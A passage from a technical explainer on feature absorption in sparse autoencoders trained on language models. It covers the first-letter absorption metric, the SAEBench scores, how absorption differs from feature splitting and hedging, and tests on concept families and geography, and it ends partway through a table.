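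Suppose the probe correctly classifies 950 test words that start with S, and the main latents fail to activate on 300 of them. If 60 words in a random sample of 200 of those 300 meet the conditions in step 4, the estimate for all 300 is 90, and the absorption rate is 90/950, or about 9%. The latents miss a larger share of the words, 300/950 or about 32%, but the other 210 missed words might involve absorption that the conditions exclude, or no absorption at all.

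Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and each is roughly the midpoint of a range that they expect to give similar results:

| Threshold | Value used | Range expected to work |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 score for a further main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead in ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The similarity threshold of 0.025 is very lenient. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, about one random direction in nine exceeds the threshold for any given probe. The threshold mainly saves time by excluding latents that clearly do not point along the probe. The typical absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. The ablation lead is harder to satisfy, and it is the metric's main strength because it ensures that the model's spelling of every word counted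 as absorbed depends heavily on an unexpected latent.

Relying on ablation also restricts the metric to the earlier layers. The model first gathers information about "dog" at that token's position, and attention then copies the relevant information to the final position, where the model answers. The researchers located this step with activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen positions and layers to see which of them affect the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the first-letter information moves at around layer 18. Changing the activation at "dog" after that point has almost no effect on the answer, so every latent there would appear unimportant. The reported rates therefore cover only layers 0 to 17. The researchers believe that absorption continues in later layers, but this metric cannot detect it there.

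Within those layers, the metric probably undercounts absorption. It requires that the main latents not fire at all, so it excludes partial absorption, in which the parent's latent still fires weakly. It also requires a single latent to dominate, so it misses words for which the first-letter direction is spread across several latents. Chanin and colleagues describe the rate as a conservative baseline because they aimed to show that absorption occurs in real SAEs. In layers 0 to 3, they also computed the rate with a version of m that subtracts the highest wrong logit instead of the average. The two curves were nearly the same, with slightly lower rates for the average.

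### Absorption rates by width, L0 and letter

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. Both trends fit the sparsity explanation. A narrow SAE may have no latent for "short" to take over the "starts with S" direction, while a wider SAE has room for many such word-specific latents. In an SAE with a lower L0, each active latent is penalized more heavily, so silencing the general one reduces the training loss more.

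*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same two trends in another set of ReLU and TopK SAEs. The absorption rate, averaged over all 26 letters, rises as the SAEs become wider and sparser.

Raising an SAE's L0 reduces absorption, but the first-letter latents then also fire on more words that start with other letters. An SAE chosen for its low absorption rate may therefore have latents that miss fewer words but give more false alarms. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and sparsity is not enough to solve absorption.

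The amount of absorption varied widely between letters, and a letter with much absorption in one SAE could have little in another. A good result for "starts with S" in one SAE therefore does not reliably predict the result for "starts with T" in the same SAE, or for "starts with S" in another. The researchers saw no obvious pattern by layer.

To check that absorption was not limited to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption appeared in all of these groups. Including Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, the results cover three ways of enforcing sparsity and models from three developers. However, they trained only a few additional SAEs, and they meant the comparison to show that absorption occurs in each design, not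 to rank the designs.

### The SAEBench version

A larger comparison of designs needed a metric that runs quickly and works in any layer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a calculation based on the probe. David Chanin helped write this version, which adopts changes suggested in the original absorption paper.

The revision also addressed cases that the original metric had missed. When the SAEBench team inspected SAEs by hand, they often found main latents that fired weakly, and groups of latents that together made up for the shortfall. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption followed one or both of these patterns. The original metric would have counted few of these cases, so its absorption rates for those SAEs could be far too low.

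The new version selects the main latents in much the same way, with k-sparse probes of up to ten latents and the same F1 threshold of 0.03. For each word that the full probe classifies correctly, it then measures contributions along the probe's direction p, a vector of length 1. A latent with activation a and decoder direction d, also of length 1, contributes a(d·p). Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total contribution of the other latents, counting only those whose contribution is positive. The whole activation x has a projection of x·p. The word's absorption score is:

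A / (A + M), if M is less than x·p

0, otherwise

Under this condition, a word can score above zero only if the main latents do not account for the full strength of the feature. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench plots 1 minus the overall score, so higher is better, but the figures below are the absorption scores themselves.

The following invented words all have an activation with a projection of 10:

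| Main latents (M) | Other latents (A) | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row is partial absorption, which the original metric would ignore. The third row resembles "short". The last row shows a weakness of the formula. The word receives the maximum score even though nothing in the SAE represents much of its first letter, because the little that is represented comes from other latents.

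The general definition includes settings that could exclude such a case. One requires the other latents to supply at least a chosen share of x·p, and another requires each of them to have a minimum cosine similarity with the probe. Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum share to 0 and the minimum similarity to −1, the lowest possible value, and placed no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so any latent with a positive contribution counts. About half of the latents unrelated to spelling would have a slightly positive overlap with the probe by chance, so some of A may be noise.

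*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a stricter score alongside this average. It counts a word as fully absorbed only if the main latents are inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, supplies most of the first-letter signal. The average measures the share of the feature that has moved to other latents, while the stricter score measures the share of words that are fully absorbed, as in the "short" example.

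### Scores by type of SAE

SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the same data in the same order. The main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

Plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption scores, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best. Matryoshka training forces small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports absorption rates of 0.05 for the Matryoshka design and 0.49 for BatchTopK, using the SAEBench tests on SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. If these rates are averages of the fractional score, the main latents in the BatchTopK SAE could have fired on every word but supplied only about half of the first-letter direction.

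Accurate reconstruction did not predict low absorption. BatchTopK had far more absorption than Matryoshka, but Bussmann and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations slightly better, explaining 72% of the variance at an L0 of 40, against 70% for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar reversal between Gated and p-annealing SAEs. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, preserved the model's behaviour better. But p-annealing SAEs, whose penalty gradually shifts during training towards counting active latents, consistently had less absorption. A developer who compares designs only by reconstruction at a given sparsity could therefore choose one with larger gaps.

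The effects of width and L0 matched the earlier findings. Absorption rose with width in every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka, and fell as L0 increased. It also rose with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This agreement matters because one metric measures absorption by ablation and the other by projection.

Results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, differed substantially on the tests that depend on known concepts, including absorption. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small model being worse at concepts such as spelling. If a model barely represents first letters, its probe directions are less reliable and the parent feature that a latent could absorb is weaker.

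### Missed words that are not absorbed

A first-letter latent can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, even with up to 11 main latents allowed per letter. No other latent had absorbed the words they missed. Unlike the gap at "short", the low recall occurred because these SAEs had no latent that represented the letter.

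The original metric works well here because no latent would be dominant, so no absorption would be counted. The SAEBench average could instead include a score of 1 for many of the missed words, for the reason shown in the last row of the table of invented words. A high average is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the main latents' recall or a stricter count.

Later studies that use the first-letter test have added filters that partly address this problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. This threshold is low, since a latent with perfect precision passes if it fires on just over a quarter of the letter's words. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which also extends the test to families of concepts, averages its scores only over letters with a probe F1 above 0.6.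 This filter removes letters that the model does not represent clearly but keeps those for which the SAE lacks a good latent.

The projection method also does not provide the causal evidence that ablation does. SAEBench would count a latent's contribution to the probe direction even if the model makes no use of it at that point. However, the method can score late layers, where ablation at the original word has no effect, and tasks that can't be posed as a prompt with a one-token answer.

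Both versions can miss absorption because of how the main latents are selected. For a letter with few words, such as X, a latent that responds to one common word and its variants might raise the F1 score by more than 0.03. It would then become a main latent, and its word would no longer count as missed. Both versions also exclude any word that the probe gets wrong. Because they need a list of correct answers, they can measure the gaps in a "starts with S" latent, but someone who has only a latent and its label cannot use them to find the inputs it misses.

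## How absorption differs from splitting, hedging and a wrong label

Absorption is one of several reasons a latent may not activate on an input that its label covers. The SAE may have split the concept between several latents, or the label may be too broad. An SAE with too few latents also learns latents that match concepts poorly, a problem called hedging that has little to do with sparsity. These problems should be distinguished because a remedy for one can worsen another.

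### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. In an early example, a small SAE had one latent for base64 text, which is binary data written as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin and colleagues found a similar division in their first-letter experiments. In a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the probe for the letter L. Latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase L, such as "LIFT", and latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase one. A k-sparse probe for L improves markedly when it can use two latents instead of one, while a probe for N hardly changes.

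They do not consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to find and name, and anyone who needs a detector for the letter can check whether either one fires. The label has a gap only if someone calls latent 7657 "words starting with L", because the latent doesn't fire on the lowercase words. Changing the label to "words starting with uppercase L" closes the gap.

An absorbed pair can look much like a split pair if we record only when latents fire. After complete absorption, "starts with S" and "short" divide the S words between them without overlap, just as the two L latents divide the L words. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by their decoder directions. In its model of splitting, several latents with the same decoder direction replace the original latent. Each fires on its own share of the inputs, and their contributions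 add up to exactly that of the original. In its model of absorption, a single latent with a different decoder direction fires in place of the original on inputs where the general and specific features occur together.

Adding up split latents therefore restores the general latent. In absorption, adding the "short" latent to the "starts with S" latent also brings in everything else the SAE encodes about "short". Someone looking for the letter would have no reason to check a latent labelled "the word 'short'". Real latents are less tidy than these models. The two L latents probably differ somewhat in decoder direction too, and Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a problematic variant of splitting.

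One way to find parent-child pairs of latents is to search for latents that fire only when a more general latent does. *Tree SAE* calls this condition activation coverage and gives an example of a latent for an unrelated concept that passed as a child because its supposed parent fired weakly on the same inputs for no meaningful reason. Complete absorption causes the opposite error, where a genuine pair fails the test because the parent's latent is off whenever the child's is on.

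### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a problem that arises when an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated feature. The latent then mixes in part of the feature that has no latent of its own. They contrast this with absorption as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
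| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of them |
| Directions distorted | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder | Encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features of length 1, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with a single latent. f₂ occurs only when f₁ does. The latent's encoder and decoder are the same vector of length 1, so training changes only the direction of that vector.

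Suppose that f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with f₂ on 10%. Let θ be the angle between the latent and f₁. The latent can reconstruct only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. This leaves a squared error of sin²θ when f₁ is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present, so the average error is:

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

It is lowest where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3, at an angle of about 17°:

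| Latent points along | θ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0° | 0.10 |
| Best direction | 17° | 0.07 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 45° | 0.15 |

A latent that points along f₁ reconstructs none of f₂. Tilting it slightly towards f₂ reconstructs some of f₂ and adds little error when f₁ occurs alone. The best direction always lies between f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and it moves towards f₁ + f₂ as the features occur together more often. If they occur together on 30% of inputs and f₁ occurs alone on 10%, the best direction is about 40° from f₁.

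The sparsity penalty does not cause this tilt. The minimum exists without any penalty and barely moves with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. Since f₂ never occurs without f₁, the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as one that points along f₁.

The researchers also trained a single-latent SAE on data in which the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The same rates led to absorption in the earlier toy model, where each feature could have its own latent, but they led to hedging when there was only one latent. The latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent in both the encoder and the decoder, close to the 0.24 that the formula gives.

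Unlike absorption, hedging leaves no gap in this case, because the latent fires whenever the parent feature is present, and somewhat more strongly when the child feature is too.

Features that are merely correlated can cause other errors. In one run, f₂ was more common when f₁ was present but also occurred without it. With a weak L1 penalty, the latent for f₁ included some of f₂, so it could fire on f₂ alone and lose precision. A stronger penalty prevented this by penalizing the extra firing more. In another run, f₂ was less common when f₁ was present, and the latent for f₁ included a negative amount of f₂. It would therefore fire more weakly when both features occur, which could be mistaken for partial absorption. The L1 penalty did not prevent this error. Adding a second latent fixed both errors, but in the parent-child case it would replace hedging with absorption.

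To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same 250 million tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how much the old directions had changed along the new ones and subtracted the change along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

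The researchers relied on decoder directions because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged in the toy model. If that is only roughly true of real SAEs, some of the change they measured could have another cause. One example does look like hedging between a parent and a child. When they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent came to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links and in links to other kinds of file.

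Narrowing an SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, and Matryoshka SAEs have a version of the same trade-off.

Too low an L0 can also mix correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports an experiment with five features, an average of two present per input, and an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four included some of it. They included a negative amount when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation. A very sparse SAE can therefore have both gaps from absorption and latents that mix features, so poor performance at a low L0 is not enough to tell which is responsible.

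### Another meaning of "absorption"

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the collapse of several children into one parent latent, and their threshold for it follows from a short calculation. Suppose that k fruits are present on one input. Each contributes v + αrᵢ, where v is the direction that all fruits share, rᵢ is a perpendicular direction specific to one fruit, and α measures how distinctive the fruits are. The activation is then:

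x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to encode it, with a penalty of λ for each active latent:

- With a separate latent for each fruit, the reconstruction is exact and k latents fire, so the loss is λk.
- With one latent for v, only one latent fires, but the specific directions are lost. The loss is α²k + λ.

The single latent is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which gives their threshold:

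λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, separate latents have a loss of 0.90 and the single latent has a loss of 1.05. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the single latent has the lower loss.

In a synthetic test, the researchers calculated the loss of both encodings for 30 combinations of family size and α. In every case, the penalty at which the single latent had the lower loss on at least half of the relevant inputs was within 6% of the prediction. This mainly checks the algebra, because the researchers had fixed both encodings in advance. They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, and in 12 of them the SAEs changed from one encoding to the other within one step of the predicted sparsity budget. The other four had families of 16, and their SAEs kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for the children's specific directions.

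Results on a language model, Pythia-160M, were mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They estimated a threshold for each family and recorded how often its words shared a strongest latent. A higher threshold should mean less sharing, so they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two. They found +0.41, so the test failed by their own criterion. They attribute much of this to family size, because words in a small family are more likely to share a strongest latent by chance.

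They then developed a new measure, the difference between how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction and how well they match its individual members. Its correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the measure's definition before applying it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91.

The second result held on families that were not used to choose the measure, so it is not just luck from trying many measures. But it controls for family size, and the estimated threshold then varies only with α, so the result shows that the SAEs represent a family's shared direction relatively better when its members are more alike. This fits the theory but does not show that SAEs switch to a single latent at the predicted penalty.

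Even if the test had fully succeeded, it would not have shown the gap that absorption leaves in a label, because a "fruit" latent that replaces the latents for individual fruits still fires on every fruit.

The threshold also applies only when at least two children are present on the same input. In the first-letter task, where Chanin and colleagues found their gaps, a token cannot be both "short" and "snake", so the theory predicts no collapse. Zhang and colleagues point out that reports of Matryoshka SAEs reducing absorption concern those gaps, not the threshold.

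They add to the confusion by describing hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They rule it out because the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.94 in the latents they checked. But hedging as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso define it changes both directions in the same way, so a hedged latent would pass this check. A mismatch would be better evidence of absorption than of hedging.

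### Is the latent or the label at fault?

A label could state the exception. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes absorption this way, with one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Similarly, "starts with S, except 'short'" describes when latent 6510 fires better than "starts with S" does. On this view, the latent works correctly and only its label is wrong.

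Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that neurons are part of the model. A mismatch between a neuron's description and its behaviour is therefore a fault in the description. SAE latents, however, are learned approximations of something in the model, so the latent can be wrong as well as its label. If a latent does not fire on an input that fits its label, it is hard to tell from a label-based test whether the label is inaccurate or the latent failed to fire when it should have.

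The main reason to call the latent defective is that ablating latent 1085 showed that the model uses the "starts with S" direction on "short". The exception therefore exists only in the SAE. Someone who used the corrected label to explain the model would wrongly conclude that the model handles the first letter of "short" differently.

The corrected label also describes only the encoder, since the decoder direction still represents "starts with S". A complete label might need a long list of exceptions, and that list could differ in another SAE.

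The evidence for a defect varies in strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features, from the claim that an activation contains some information up to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale. A claim near the top requires an intervention, which means changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues used both a probe and an intervention for "short", whereas SAEBench's projection score involves no intervention. Even the ablation of "short" used prompts that asked for first letters, so it does not show that the model uses the letter when the word appears in ordinary text.

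The opposing argument is that the expected feature is the analyst's choice. Researchers chose first letters for convenience, and training does not reward an SAE for matching them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a human concept and the inputs that activate a latent as sets. "Starts with S" and "starts with S, except 'short'" are different sets, and one latent can match only one of them exactly. The first is easier to name in English, but that does not make it a better unit for describing the network. A set of inputs that looks arbitrary could also correspond to a concept that people have no word for.

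This argument is weak for "short", because the ablation evidence about the model does not depend on which sets have names. It is stronger for a concept such as deception. A "deception" latent that misses white lies would be defective if another latent has absorbed them, but not if the model does not group white lies with other deception.

### Latents that break down further

If SAEs reliably found the model's own units, analysts could take the latents as given and adjust the labels to fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, which would be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

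One test of completeness compared SAEs of different widths trained on GPT-2 small by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed some information entirely. Other latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. For example, a small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two.

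One test of whether SAE latents are atomic used a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, it learned to rebuild each from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a "Rugby" latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

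Judging by the letters in these examples, the "Rugby" latent seems to contain some of the "starts with R" direction, just as latent 1085 contains some of "starts with S". This is what absorption would look like in a child latent. But absorption also requires that a "starts with R" latent fail to activate on "Rugby", which the experiment did not test.

The decompositions are informative about the latents. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decompositions are incomplete. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so they may be no more fundamental than those latents. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the true units, and recommend choosing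 an SAE's width to suit the task.

The set of latents an SAE learns is also not unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their latents. Absorption may contribute. EleutherAI, a research organisation, suggests that different training runs can settle on different patterns of absorption if those patterns give a similar loss. If an exception for "short" appeared in one run but not in another, it would be a result of the training run, since the model is the same in both.

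These findings are evidence against treating any SAE's list of latents as the list of features the model itself uses. They also make it harder to say what the correct latent would have been, because a wider or narrower SAE might reasonably divide the S words differently. But even if there is no single correct list, latent 6510 is defective if the model uses the same direction for "short" as for other S words. Similarly, an "Asia" latent that doesn't activate on India is defective if the model uses its "Asia" direction for India, and mislabelled if it does not.

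## Absorption in hierarchies other than spelling

The argument from sparsity applies to any nested pair of features, so SAEs should also absorb "female" into "Lily" and "Asia" into "India". Spelling could still be a special case, because every token has a first letter whatever the text is about, and that letter is seldom useful to a model processing a story.

### "Female words" in a model of children's stories

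Bussmann and colleagues describe a case in a four-layer language model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Noa Nabeshima, joint first author with Bussmann, trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on this model to track what happens to a latent as the SAE grows.

In the SAE with 300 latents, latent 65 fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a close counterpart, latent 66, which often fails to fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Latent 359 responds to "Lily" and latent 861 to "Sue". Someone who labelled latent 66 from its activating texts would probably still write "female words".

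In wider SAEs the general latent can disappear altogether, which Nabeshima calls fragmentation. In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original "female words" latent fires only on variants of "she". The labels of the active latents then no longer show that the model treats "Lily" and "Sue" as the same kind of name. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a latent labelled "female words" in place, but its label is too broad.

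The example closely resembles the gap at "short", but it lacks the evidence that made that case convincing. It has no ground truth, only a comparison with a latent in a smaller SAE, and that latent need not match any concept the model uses. Nabeshima also picked the latents by hand, and the example includes no probe for "female" and no ablation of the "Lily" latent.

### Ten families of concepts

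Everyday categories such as weekdays allow a stricter test because they have few members. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi extended the first-letter benchmark to ten families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family is a parent feature and its 4 to 16 members are the children, so "Monday" implies "weekday" just as "short" implies "starts with S".

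The researchers collected natural occurrences of each family's members from the Pile, a large text dataset, and added unrelated tokens. They recorded GPT-2 small's activations at layer 7 and trained a linear probe for each family on half of the examples. They then used sparse probes to select the family's main latents, with the same F1 threshold of 0.03 as before.

The mean score again measures how much of the probe direction comes from other latents when the main ones fall short. Dalili and Mahdavi set stricter limits than the SAEBench defaults. At most three other latents count, each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the activation's projection onto it. An SAE that barely represents the family should therefore no longer receive a high score by accident. Dalili and Mahdavi also report the stricter full-absorption score,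 which requires a single other latent to supply that 40%.

They compared three ordinary designs with their own, which replaces single latents with groups. Each of its 4,096 groups has six decoder directions that switch on and off together, and 20 groups are active on each token. That makes 24,576 directions with 120 active, the same numbers as in the ordinary SAEs. The absorption scores, averaged over three training runs, were:

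| Design | Families, mean | Families, full | Letters, mean | Letters, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 25.0% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 29.6% | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 25.2% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Subspace-aware | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 8.7% |

This evidence suggests that absorption also occurs in hierarchies other than spelling. In the ordinary SAEs, full absorption was about as common for families as for letters, and the mean scores for families were higher. The individual figures are less certain. TopK's mean family score had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across the three runs, and the Matryoshka design had the most absorption on letters here, although it had the least in SAEBench's main comparison.

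The family scores may also count some fragmentation as absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each day of the week but none for days of the week in general. The selection step could accept all seven as main latents, and then nothing would count as absorbed. But if it stopped after five, the other two days could count as absorbed, even though there is no general latent with a gap.

It is harder to tell how much the subspace-aware design helps. On families, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each of the design's groups as one unit but scored each latent in the ordinary SAEs separately, so a group could respond to "Monday" along one direction and "Tuesday" along another and still count as one unit. When they cut the group size from six directions to two, the mean family score rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, while the letter score rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Much of the advantage on families therefore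 depends on group size.

The letter scores give a fairer comparison because they are based on single directions in every design. The subspace-aware SAE had about half as much absorption as TopK at an L0 of 120, but slightly more than BatchTopK at an L0 of 60 (10.7% compared with 9.1%).

A group's activations do distinguish its members. A linear classifier identified the member, such as the particular weekday, 86% of the time from one group's activations, compared with 69% from up to six latents of the best ordinary SAE. But the design reconstructed activations less accurately, and machine-written labels were worse at predicting when its groups fired.

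The same work offers another reason why families break up. In the model Mistral 7B, the activations for months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order, and no single direction can represent a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature that occupies d dimensions, in activations of length t, and allow only k latents to fire for it, where k is less than d. They prove that the number of decoder directions needed to keep the error below ε grows at least in proportion to:

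(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a ring in a plane with one active latent, d = 2 and k = 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this lower bound. If two latents can fire together, two directions are enough in this calculation, which allows negative activations. An SAE could therefore split the months among many latents because "month" is a multidimensional feature, even if no month's latent has absorbed a parent's direction. The family scores do not distinguish this explanation from absorption.

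### Cities, countries and continents

Geography seems ideal for testing absorption, since reference works list the country and continent of every city. Karvonen and colleagues name India and Asia as a pair in which absorption is likely, but SAEBench measures absorption only on first letters. Its geographic test, RAVEL, measures whether an experimenter can change one fact about a city without changing others.

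*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) applied the RAVEL benchmark to 40 cities for which the model gives the correct country and continent. In one kind of trial, the experimenters replace the values of the "country" latents for Toronto with their values for Tokyo. If those latents encode only the country, the model should then give Japan as Toronto's country but still give North America as its continent.

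A "Canada" latent that had absorbed "North America" would fail the test, because replacing it would also remove information about the continent. But any other mixture of the two facts would cause the same failure, so failing is not specific evidence of absorption. The test also doesn't measure whether a "North America" latent is inactive on Canadian cities.

Reducing absorption on letters does not necessarily improve the RAVEL score. *C²R* (2026) describes a training penalty that lowered first-letter absorption in BatchTopK SAEs but left their RAVEL score about the same. Either the improvement did not extend to facts about cities and people, or RAVEL is insensitive to this kind of gap. The WordNet families that Zhang and colleagues used also have known parents and children, but their test compared decoder directions and did not count missed inputs.

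### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a large enough SAE, with enough latents active at once, contains latents for both parent and child features. If they are right, absorption does not always grow with width, and scaling up SAEs need not make their general labels less and less reliable.

They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, with at most K present in any input. An SAE usually has far fewer latents than there are atoms, so it has to leave some out or merge them. According to their "recovery principle", it will still learn the most common atoms as they are, and a wider SAE will learn those same atoms plus rarer ones.

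In their illustration, a person with a small vocabulary sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but the person could not use it for a tree in a field without a second word that removes the sidewalk from its meaning. The two words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all of these scenes without requiring a larger vocabulary.

Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is present in an input. Let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

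pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The SAE must be allowed K active latents, and its reconstruction error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. "Recovers" means that one latent has nearly the right decoder direction and that some latent fires on nearly the right inputs.

As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of m, so an SAE has to be four times as wide to guarantee twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

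This theorem doesn't apply to parents and children, because it requires each atom to sometimes occur without each of the others. A second theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If these families are common enough, the theorem guarantees latents that fire on nearly the right inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that their decoder directions are right.

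That proof starts from different assumptions than the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the loss, so the two don't contradict each other. Chanin and colleagues penalize the SAE for every activation, so switching off the parent's latent reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow up to K active latents, enough for all the atoms present, and don't penalize their use, so the SAE gains nothing by switching off the parent's latent.

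The proofs also differ in that Chanin and colleagues give the parent and child the same strength, while Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger. Suppose the parent is present at 0.5 and the child at 0.8. A child's latent that has fully absorbed the parent and fires at 0.8 adds 0.8 of the parent's direction, which is 0.3 too much. The parent's latent would have to fire at −0.3 to correct this, but latents cannot be negative. Complete absorption therefore causes a reconstruction error that separate latents would avoid.

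The theorem gives conditions under which absorption stops being worthwhile, so it does not refute the proof. Whether an SAE for a real model meets those conditions is an empirical question.

### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for example so that a search engine can compare documents. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on each model's vectors. They then looked for latents that matched the categories in three hierarchies with known answers:

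| Hierarchy | Categories | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word beginnings | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter beginnings | Spelling of 200,000 common English words |
| Geography | 6 continents, 87 countries | Records of 69,182 cities in the GeoNames database |
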